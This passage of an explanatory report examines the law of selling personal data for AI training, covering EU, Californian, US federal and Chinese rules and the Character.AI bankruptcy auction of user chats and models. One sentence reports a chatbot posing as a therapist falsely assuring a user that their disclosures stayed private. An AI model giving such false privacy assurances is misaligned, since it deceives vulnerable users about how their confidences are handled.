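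| A model that is truly anonymous | Nothing under the GDPR |

The firm therefore has a reason to mix Ada's messages with other people's. The harder it is to identify her from the resulting model, the less it affects the firm if she changes her mind. Her rights are strongest over a twin, which is also the product whose value depends most on her.

If the training was unlawful from the start, perhaps because the firm never asked Ben, regulators have stronger powers. They can fine the firm, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If the firm cannot separate that part, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so regulators would consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, and whether retraining would be enough. An order to delete a small adapter is much easier to justify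 than one to delete a model that cost millions of euros to train.

A firm that unlawfully trained a model on personal data may be able to keep using it by making it anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR would no longer apply to the use of such a model, and that the unlawful training should not make this later use unlawful. Regulators could still punish the original training, but the firm would still profit from data it had no right to use if the fine was smaller than the model's earnings.

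### Paying for a service with data

Many people get online services by providing personal data instead of money. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) gives them some of the same protections as paying customers. For example, a user might give an app their browsing history in return for a digital twin. If the app does not work as promised, the user can demand that the company fix it, or can end the contract.

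A customer who provides data instead of money has a stronger right to end the contract. She can do so even over a minor fault, because there is no price to reduce. A customer who paid money can ask for part of it back, but can end the contract only if the fault is more than minor. When a customer who provided data ends the contract, the company must follow the GDPR when handling her personal data.

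Yet the directive's introduction states that "personal data cannot be considered as a commodity". The legal scholar Sofia Maria Lener, who examines how Italy incorporated the directive into its consumer code, argues that this creates serious doubts about what the consumer is providing. The law recognises that people exchange data for services, but denies that data is comparable to a price.

The directive can be read as giving consumers remedies against a company that has already taken their data, without giving the company a right to keep it. It leaves to national law what happens to the contract when a consumer withdraws consent. It does not cover Ada's sale, because the firm gives her money rather than a digital service. European consumer law therefore protects someone who trades her messages for a faulty app more fully than someone who sells them for €50.

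### Meta and the price of saying no

The dispute over Meta's "consent or pay" offer concerns the reverse transaction, in which people pay a company not to use their data. In November 2023, Meta began asking European users of Facebook and Instagram to accept personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month, or €12.99 if they subscribed on a phone. Meta could cite the 2023 ruling, in which the judges said that a company might offer people who refused consent an equivalent service "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

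In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that large platforms would usually not get valid consent if they let users choose only between accepting behavioural advertising and paying a fee. The Law Society of Ireland's *Personal data is not a tradeable commodity, says EDPB* reports that the board asked platforms to consider offering an equivalent alternative without a fee, and said that any fee they do charge should not effectively prevent people from choosing freely. A free version could, for instance, carry advertising that uses little or no personal data.

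The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under a separate competition law, the Digital Markets Act. By then, Meta had cut its prices to €5.99 and €7.99 and introduced a free option with less personalised advertising. In December 2025, Meta agreed to give users a clearer choice from January 2026.

The median respondent in Winegar and Sunstein's survey would pay $5 a month for privacy but demand $80 to give it up. Someone with those preferences would probably accept Meta's tracking rather than pay €9.99, but would refuse to sell the same data for several times that amount. Accepting the tracking is therefore weak evidence that a person does not mind it.

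Ada would lose nothing she already had by refusing the €50, so the offer puts less pressure on her than Meta's put on its users. It could still be unfair if her employer made it, or if a platform all her friends depended on closed her account when she refused. European law sets no price at which an offer becomes coercive. Regulators look at what a person loses by refusing, how much power the other side has, and whether there is a real alternative.

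### Neutral intermediaries

Laudon wanted fiduciaries to manage people's data for them. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, created something similar, called data intermediation services. These connect people who have data with companies that want it.

An intermediary must be neutral. It may not use the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, and must run the service through a separate legal entity. It may not offer better terms to people who buy its other products. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests, explain how buyers will use the data, and give them tools to withdraw consent. It must notify a national authority before it starts.

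Most apps that buy personal data probably fall outside these rules. The law does not cover a company that collects data, adds substantial value to it and licenses the result without connecting the contributors to those who use the data. Kled, which labels people's photos and resells them, fits this description fairly well. A data pool whose members deal with buyers through a common service is more likely to count as an intermediary.

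Few companies have wanted the role, and the EU's public register listed at most a few dozen intermediaries in 2025. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a compromise text from June that national governments had not yet approved, describes the rules as too strict for intermediaries to make money sustainably. It would make the scheme voluntary and let a company offer other services alongside its intermediary work, provided it kept the two separate. *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that compulsory registration was meant to attach enforceable obligations to the label.

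Both arguments have some merit. A neutral broker that earns nothing cannot help Ada, but a broker that also sells AI tools has a reason to recommend buyers who use those tools.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The change to intermediaries is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would also move the Data Governance Act's rules into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

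The part of the package about AI regulation took effect in July 2026, but the part about data is still a proposal. On 21 October 2026, national governments agreed on their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Parliament and the governments must then negotiate with the Commission, so the text could still change a great deal.

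The position's most important change for Ada concerns AI training. A new Article 88bis would state that companies may rely on a legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or operate AI (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Companies often do this already, but lawyers disagree about whether the law allows it. People could object to the use of their data, and companies would have to take protective measures.

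| | Current law | The governments' position |
|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | Possible under a legitimate interest, but disputed | An explicit rule permits it on that ground |
| Sensitive data that ends up in a training set by chance | Needs explicit consent or another exception | A new exception covers it, but the company must delete what it finds |
| Data with names replaced by codes | A recipient may have to treat it as personal data, depending on the case | Not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people |

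The second change would make it much easier to use messages like Ben's. If the firm had not deliberately collected his health data, one message about antidepressants might no longer make the whole dataset unlawful. If deletion was technically impossible, the firm would have to keep the information out of the model's answers and prevent it from reaching anyone else. That duty could still stop the firm from selling the model's weights, because the buyer might extract the message from them.

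White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that governments rejected a larger change and kept the existing definition of personal data, as Europe's privacy regulators had urged. Under the narrower definition the Commission wanted, information would not count as personal for a company merely because somebody else could identify the person.

The privacy group noyb describes the result as "digital expropriation". In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems argues that under the text, AI companies' profits would usually outweigh people's right to privacy. Noyb adds that the promised safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. Cornelißen is less pessimistic, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. Noyb says Germany supported the text, but Rudl and Cornelißen report that it voted against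 it.

Industry has the opposite complaint. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), which trade associations sent before the vote, welcomes the exception for incidental sensitive data but argues that the compromise does too little for AI development. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards. But Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

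If the governments' version became law, it would probably lower the price of data that companies already hold. A platform that could train on its users' posts without asking would have little reason to offer each of them €50. A firm without Ada's private messages would still have to get them from her, so it would be paying her mainly for access. People's right to object would give them some bargaining power, but only if many used it.

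### California and a proposed American law

California's privacy law lets the businesses it covers pay people for permission to collect, keep or sell their personal information, as long as they actively agree and can withdraw at any time. The terms may not be unjust, unreasonable, coercive or "usurious", a word normally used for excessive interest on a loan.

The state's regulations also require the business to publish a good-faith estimate of what the data is worth and explain how it reached that figure. If it offered Ada $50 and had to state that her messages were worth $200 to it, she would know she could ask for more. Such a notice would help Brox's participants, who do not know how much customers pay to question their twins. However, the business chooses how to value the data, and an average for all its users might be a poor guide to what Ada's own data is worth.

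In California too, a contract that waives these rights is void. Since 2025, the state's law has also made clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. California therefore resembles Europe in letting people withdraw, but it generally lets businesses use and sell ordinary personal data until the person concerned objects.

The United States has no equivalent federal privacy law. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted works without their express prior consent, including to train AI. A person who won could receive her loss, three times the company's profit, or $1,000, whichever was largest. The bill would also bar companies from hiding requests for consent in privacy policies or forcing people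 into private arbitration. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The $1,000 minimum is twenty times Ada's $50 payment. A firm that used the messages of 10,000 people without permission could owe them at least $10 million, while licences at $50 each would cost $500,000. A credible threat of owing that much would do more to create a market for consent than a right that people can enforce only by proving a small loss.

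### China's three separate rights

China has tried to encourage trade in data without deciding who owns it. In December 2022, the Communist Party and the State Council published a policy that separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it. One company might hold Ada's messages while a second trained a model on them and a third sold access to the model. Each company could trade its right without needing to own the messages.

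These rights belong mainly to businesses. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, individuals can still withdraw consent, and a company normally needs a person's separate consent before giving her data to another company. The 2022 policy also suggests that trustees could represent individuals and supervise how companies use their data, an idea close to Laudon's.

Local governments in China have set up data exchanges where companies list and trade data products. The first opened in Guiyang in 2015, and others followed in cities including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. In 2023, the Guiyang exchange reported what it called China's first lawful trade in personal data. Job seekers let a company turn their CVs into a data product for employers and received a share of the proceeds.

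Most Chinese data trading reportedly still takes place outside the data exchanges. The exchanges can check where data came from and record who bought it, but a company that trusts its supplier can avoid the exchange's fees by buying directly. An exchange can also do little to prevent copying once a buyer has the data.

### Should people be able to sell their data for good?

European lawmakers have generally avoided creating ownership of data. According to a passage in the Data Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, rules on who may access and use the data from connected products are preferable to exclusive rights over it. The main argument for creating ownership is that it would give people something definite to sell.

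Suppose the firm would earn €80 from a permanent licence to Ada's messages, but expects one seller in four to withdraw halfway through. Each withdrawal would lose the firm €40 in earnings and cost it another €40 for retraining. The average licence is therefore worth €60, so the right to withdraw lowers the most the firm would pay by €20. If Ada would rather have the €20, a rule that forbids her to give up the right makes her worse off, and this loss matters most to people who need the money.

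Property rights might also protect Ada after she sells her data, because they can bind everyone who later receives it, while an ordinary contract binds only the firm that signed it. But the GDPR already applies to later companies without making Ada an owner. And if she sold full ownership, the buyer would hold the property right and could perhaps use it against her.

One reason for rights that people cannot sell away is that Ada can estimate what her messages reveal today, but not what a model in ten years will infer from them. Park and colleagues warned their interview participants about this. A person who can always withdraw does not have to predict every future use. In this respect, the GDPR treats a data licence rather like a paid job, which people can always leave.

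Harm to others is another reason. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed explained that a society may forbid a sale when it harms people outside the deal and nobody can easily put a price on that harm. Ben's messages fit this description. But barring Ada from selling her right only partly solves this problem, because she can still license her data. If a buyer uses it to estimate her sister's risk of illness, the sister may have rights over the estimate, but she had no say in the licence.

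In *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* (2004), the legal scholar Paul Schwartz proposed "hybrid inalienability", a middle option between full ownership and a complete ban on payment. People could sell a first use of their data, but they would keep the right to leave and could block its transfer to other companies. Ada could take her €50 and let the firm train a model, but stop the firm from selling the model to others. Firms that planned to resell the model would pay less, but the terms would still suit a buyer that wanted the model only for itself.

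Schwartz's scheme still requires Ada to find out who has her data. The GDPR lets her ask the first firm which companies received it, but if one of those companies has secretly passed on a copy, the first firm may not know.

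## Character.AI: selling chats and models in bankruptcy

A bankrupt company can sell its users' data openly if a judge approves. Character.AI, an American chatbot platform that investors once valued at more than $1 billion, is trying to sell its app, its AI models and the private conversations of millions of people. Its users invent characters, such as a detective, a boyfriend or a therapist, and publish them for others to talk to. A year of these chats could reveal more about someone than a diary would. People typically spend two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

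Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm they blamed on its chatbots. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that the company's banker blamed the lawsuits and investigations for buyers' lack of interest.

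### From $10 million to $24.7 million

The company divided its assets into two lots. Disney made the opening bid for the first, offering $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The second lot included the app and the chats, and the company chose a $10 million cash offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bid. Delaware had registered this bidder on 13 November, one day before the company selected it.

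Lawyers call an opening bidder of this kind a stalking horse. Its offer sets a minimum price, and in return it usually receives a fee if somebody else wins. Smirks and Pangs would have received $350,000, or 3.5% of its bid, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character Technologies asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge, Brendan Shannon, accepted the bid only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

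The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale in late November, but the auction went ahead on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company values the full bid, including non-cash items, at more than $32 million. Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) adds that Immersive Holdings came second with $22.5 million plus non-cash items, and would become the buyer if the first deal fell through.

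Disney won its licence for $20 million. The licence never expires and is not exclusive. It covers code for training and safety, but not user data or finished models.

Both sales still need Shannon's approval. He will hear arguments on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete the sales around the end of the month.

### Two accounts of the same sale

The states say that Character.AI is auctioning private chats after promising not to. Its privacy policy told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes chats in which people told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and others in which characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations. Each chat comes with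 the user's profile, internet address and any risk score the company assigned. Under the terms the states saw, the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data without telling anyone.

The company replies, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running, and the data has to move with it so that users keep access to their accounts, characters and old conversations. The company also says that accounts of users under 18, and any data associated with them, will not transfer.

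Both accounts can be true. Fans of CarynAI would have expected the chatbot to remember them, and regular users of Character.AI expect the same. But a buyer that holds the chats to provide this memory could also use them to target advertising or train new models.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November did little to prevent this. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the seller's promises about consent and age checks lapsed once the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that. The contract also required a court order to transfer the data without asking users for consent again, protect the buyer from claims over past conversations, and impose no duties the buyer had not accepted.

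The package includes the platform's accounts with advertising networks, according to Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). The exclusion of minors' accounts suggests that the terms improved, so the final contract may be stricter. The company's announcement says that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but users would struggle to enforce that commitment unless the contract or the court order repeats it.

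The exclusion of minors also has gaps. A child who entered a false birth date has an adult account unless the company noticed. So does someone who joined at 16 and has since turned 18, even though they wrote many of the messages as a child. There may be many accounts of this second kind, because Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Most of the chats that teenagers held before then without hiding their age are about a year old or more. The states asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, which goes further than the company's promise about accounts.

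### At most about $1.30 an account

The states count more than 21 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to minors. If the other 19 million transfer, the cash price comes to about $1.30 an account. Including accounts in other countries would lower that figure. The opening bid of $10 million, which the states understood to include minors' accounts, came to about 48 cents an account.

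Many accounts are probably inactive, so the price can also be calculated per active user. The filing described by Smalley lists 12 million users a month worldwide, which would put the price at about $2.06 each. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' first notice to the court gave a figure of more than 20 million, which would put the price below $1.24 each.

The data sold for less than this, because the $24.7 million also covers the brand, the website, the apps, the models and 58 contracts for servers and other services. However, the chats could be worth more than $1.30 an account to the buyer. The platform would lose another $24.7 million in about three months, so a buyer that expects the losses to continue must value the package at more than it paid.

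Users receive none of the money. The two sales together bring in $44.7 million in cash, which goes towards the $50 million the company owed. Families with lawsuits may have claims as creditors, but writing the chats does not make users creditors. The people who invented the characters receive nothing for them either.

Neon would have paid $18 for two hours of phone calls, and the average Character.AI user spends two hours a day on the platform. The comparison is rough because recorded speech and typed role-play are different products. Still, an ordinary user could have afforded to outbid the buyer for her own chats, had the auction allowed her to bid for them.

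### What bankruptcy law asks about data

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell assets outside the normal course of business if a judge approves. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies says it wants to sell "free and clear", which means the buyer takes the assets without the company's debts or most claims against it. This raises the price, since few people would bid for a chatbot company if they also had to defend its lawsuits.

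Congress added a privacy rule to section 363 in 2005, after a dispute over Toysmart, an online toy shop. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information, then went bankrupt in 2000 and tried to sell it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, eventually paid $50,000 to have the customer list destroyed.

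Under the rule, a judge has to consider these questions:

1. Does the sale include personally identifiable information that people gave the company to obtain a product or service for personal use?
2. Did the company's privacy policy, as it stood on the day of the bankruptcy filing, forbid transferring that information to unconnected companies? If not, the special rule does not apply.
3. If the policy did forbid it, is this particular sale nevertheless consistent with the policy?
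4. If it is not consistent, has an ombudsman had the chance to advise the court, and has anybody shown that the sale would break another law?

The first question leaves out much of the data that companies now sell. The definition covers only consumers, so the workers whose emails Spirit Airlines sold could not rely on it. It lists details such as names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. It does not list confessions to a chatbot, but other information can count if disclosing it would let somebody identify or contact the person. Character.AI's chats come with profiles, so they fit the definition more easily than conversations without names would.

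The main dispute is over the second question. The company argues that its policy allowed it to transfer data in a sale, so the law did not require an ombudsman. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous". The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer, and the Trustee wanted to know what was in earlier versions and how users learned of the changes.

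A company could exploit the rule by rewriting its policy shortly before it files. It isn't clear that Character.AI did this. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) found an archived policy from August 2025 that already allowed the company to disclose "certain information" when it sold assets, but someone who joined in 2022 may have agreed to different terms. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, since none of these protections apply if the policy permits transfers.

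The company promised not to sell information for money, but California's privacy law does not count a transfer as a sale if a buyer takes over a business, including in bankruptcy, and uses the data lawfully. A buyer that wants to depart substantially from the earlier promises must notify people first. This exception supports the company's account if the buyer actually runs the platform. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley in October that the old policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to a change. The states read the contract that appeared in November as imposing no such duty.

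Chatbots had also promised some users privacy. In a test by consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A judge might not treat that as company policy, because it came from a model playing a part, but it could support a claim that the service deceived people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information its chatbot gave a passenger about refunds.

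### What the privacy ombudsman can do

An ombudsman in a bankruptcy independently advises the judge on how a sale could strengthen or weaken consumers' privacy, what it could cost them, and how the court could reduce the harm. For example, she might recommend leaving conversations about health out of the sale, asking users to agree before their chats move, or making the buyer keep the old privacy policy. She cannot block the sale herself.

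At a hearing on 30 October, Shannon encouraged the company to accept an ombudsman but did not require one. He later ordered the appointment, and on 18 November the U.S. Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a release from Oregon's attorney general, states that her review covers accounts, chats, AI-related assets and the running of the platform, so her role is broad enough to include the models. But she had 19 days to examine a company with tens of millions of accounts, and the law requires an ombudsman to be appointed only seven days before the hearing.

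The states had asked for nine conditions on user data before she was appointed. A draft sale contract filed on 5 November contained none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). By the end of the month, the states wanted the judge to reject the opening bidder.

### The precedent of 23andMe

The closest precedent is 23andMe, which tested customers' saliva for information about their ancestry and health. It filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025 with genetic data from about 15 million people. Its privacy statement allowed it to transfer data in a bankruptcy, but the court still appointed an ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards.

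The drug company Regeneron won an auction for 23andMe in May 2025 with a bid of $256 million. Anne Wojcicki, who co-founded 23andMe and ran it until the bankruptcy, then got the bidding reopened. Her non-profit, TTAM Research Institute, won with $305 million. More than two dozen states had sued to stop 23andMe from selling genetic data without each customer's consent. Many dropped their opposition after TTAM accepted privacy conditions, but California and several others did not. The judge approved the sale on 27 June, and it closed in July.

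TTAM agreed to follow 23andMe's existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data or leave its research programme at any time. It had to email customers instructions for doing so before the sale closed. It also agreed to set up a privacy advisory board, offer two years of identity theft monitoring, and restrict who could receive the genetic data in any later sale or bankruptcy.

By June 2025 about 1.9 million customers, or some 15%, had asked 23andMe to delete their data. The winning bid was still higher than Regeneron's, which suggests that the remaining records were enough for the buyer's purposes, although Wojcicki may also have had personal reasons to pay more. Deletion could not remove data from completed research.

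| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Non-profit led by the company's co-founder | Company owned by a venture fund |
| Price | $305 million | $24.7 million in cash, or over $32 million in total |
| People or accounts | About 15 million customers | About 19 million adult American accounts, plus others abroad |
| Highest possible price for each one's data | About $20 | About $1.30 |
| Privacy terms | Buyer's commitments, approved by the court | Awaiting the judge's decision |

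The prices differ partly because TTAM also bought testing, research and telehealth services. Genetic data also stays useful throughout a person's life and reveals something about her relatives. A role-play chat probably goes out of date faster, but it may contain secrets that a genetic test cannot show.

The 23andMe sale supports the view that a court can approve a transfer of very sensitive data without asking every person for consent again. It also gives Shannon a list of conditions that one buyer accepted. The states in the Character.AI case have a harder problem in one respect, because 23andMe's customers mainly worried about stored records, while Character.AI has also used people's conversations to train the models it wants to sell.

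### Why deleting the chats leaves the models

Suppose a 15-year-old told a chatbot in 2024 that her stepfather hit her, and the company trained a model on the conversation. Deleting her account this month would not change that model, and the right prompt might still bring out what she wrote, as happened in some of the experiments on memorisation and unlearning.

So even if her account were excluded, the sale would still include what the company learned from it. Bryan Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company discloses that it trains on users' interactions. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI collected data from children under 13 without verified parental permission and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

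Even if the models reveal nothing about any child, the company may still profit from conversations it had no right to use. A model could be worth more because it learned from teenagers what keeps them talking. The states asked Shannon to exclude certain categories of sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on them.

### The FTC's orders to destroy models

The states rely on two cases in which the FTC required a company to destroy models as well as data. Such a model deletion order prevents a company from deleting unlawfully collected data but keeping the models built with it.

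The first case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned it on, when it was already on for most users and they could not turn it off. The company used faces from users' photos to develop technology that it sold to other businesses. It also kept photos after people closed their accounts. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and destroy the models and algorithms it had built with users' biometric information.

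WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC accused WW and Kurbo of collecting details such as children's weight and food intake without properly obtaining their parents' consent. In 2022 they agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had collected unlawfully from children under 13, and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

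These orders required companies to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so nobody had to calculate how much each child or photograph had contributed, as Data Shapley would require. But the same rule could destroy an expensive model even if only one-thousandth of its training data was unlawful.

Both cases ended in settlements, so they give Shannon examples rather than a binding rule. The FTC had also investigated the companies before settling, while a bankruptcy court has only a few weeks to decide and has not established what Character.AI did wrong. Shannon could instead leave the disputed models out of the sale. They would then remain with Character Technologies, and destroying them would require a separate order or agreement. European regulators can order deletion too, as *Opinion 28/2024* explains, but only for data and models that fall under European law.

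### Which chats went into which model

Character Technologies told the proposed buyer that it kept records showing, in material respects, the source of each model's training data and which consents applied. These records could show whether a model was trained directly on minors' chats, which is the simplest question to resolve. Jones argues that the court should have someone examine them before approving the sale.

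The answer becomes less clear when a company builds one model from another. Suppose Character.AI trained model A on chats from everyone, including children, and then made model B by fine-tuning A on adults' chats alone. It then used B to write conversations and trained model C on them, starting from another company's base model. The records would list children's chats for A but not for B or C.

Model B still starts from weights that the children's chats helped to set, so an order covering models built "in part" with their data would probably apply to it. C shares no weights with A, but through B's practice conversations it may have learned habits that came from the children. A court could draw the line at A, B or C. If it chose a later model, more models would be destroyed, including some with a weaker connection to the original data.

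Retraining A without the minors' chats would not remove every other copy either. Google hired Character.AI's founders in 2024 and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Disney would now receive training code. An order covering only the models Smirks and Pangs is buying would not affect what other companies already hold. It is not publicly known how much users' chats shaped the technology Google licensed.

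Scoring data during training, as in-run Data Shapley does, could measure the influence of minors' chats on the models better than a list of files could. This would work only if the company had scored the data during training or kept enough intermediate copies of the models. A bankrupt company can hardly afford to retrain its models without the chats and compare the results.

### The cost of waiting

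Jones wants the court to pause the sale until the court knows how the company built the models. The company says it cannot support a much longer process. At its reported rate of loss, a one-month delay would use up about a third of the cash Smirks and Pangs has offered. Creditors would bear that cost even if the investigation found nothing wrong, and the buyer might withdraw.

On the other hand, an error about the data would be harder to correct after the sale closes. A buyer could copy the chats within hours, and the contract includes a request for the court to protect the buyer from claims about past events. Shannon could let the platform transfer while an independent custodian keeps the most sensitive chats and the disputed models until the ombudsman has examined their records. Until then, the buyer would have to use other models, which would make the platform less attractive to users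 and reduce the price the buyer was willing to pay.

He has some bargaining power because there is a second bidder. If Smirks and Pangs refused conditions like TTAM's and Immersive Holdings accepted them, Immersive could buy the platform for $2.2 million less in cash. But if both refused, the platform might have to close. Its users would lose their characters and conversations, and the court would still have to decide whether to destroy the chats and models or let somebody else bid for them.
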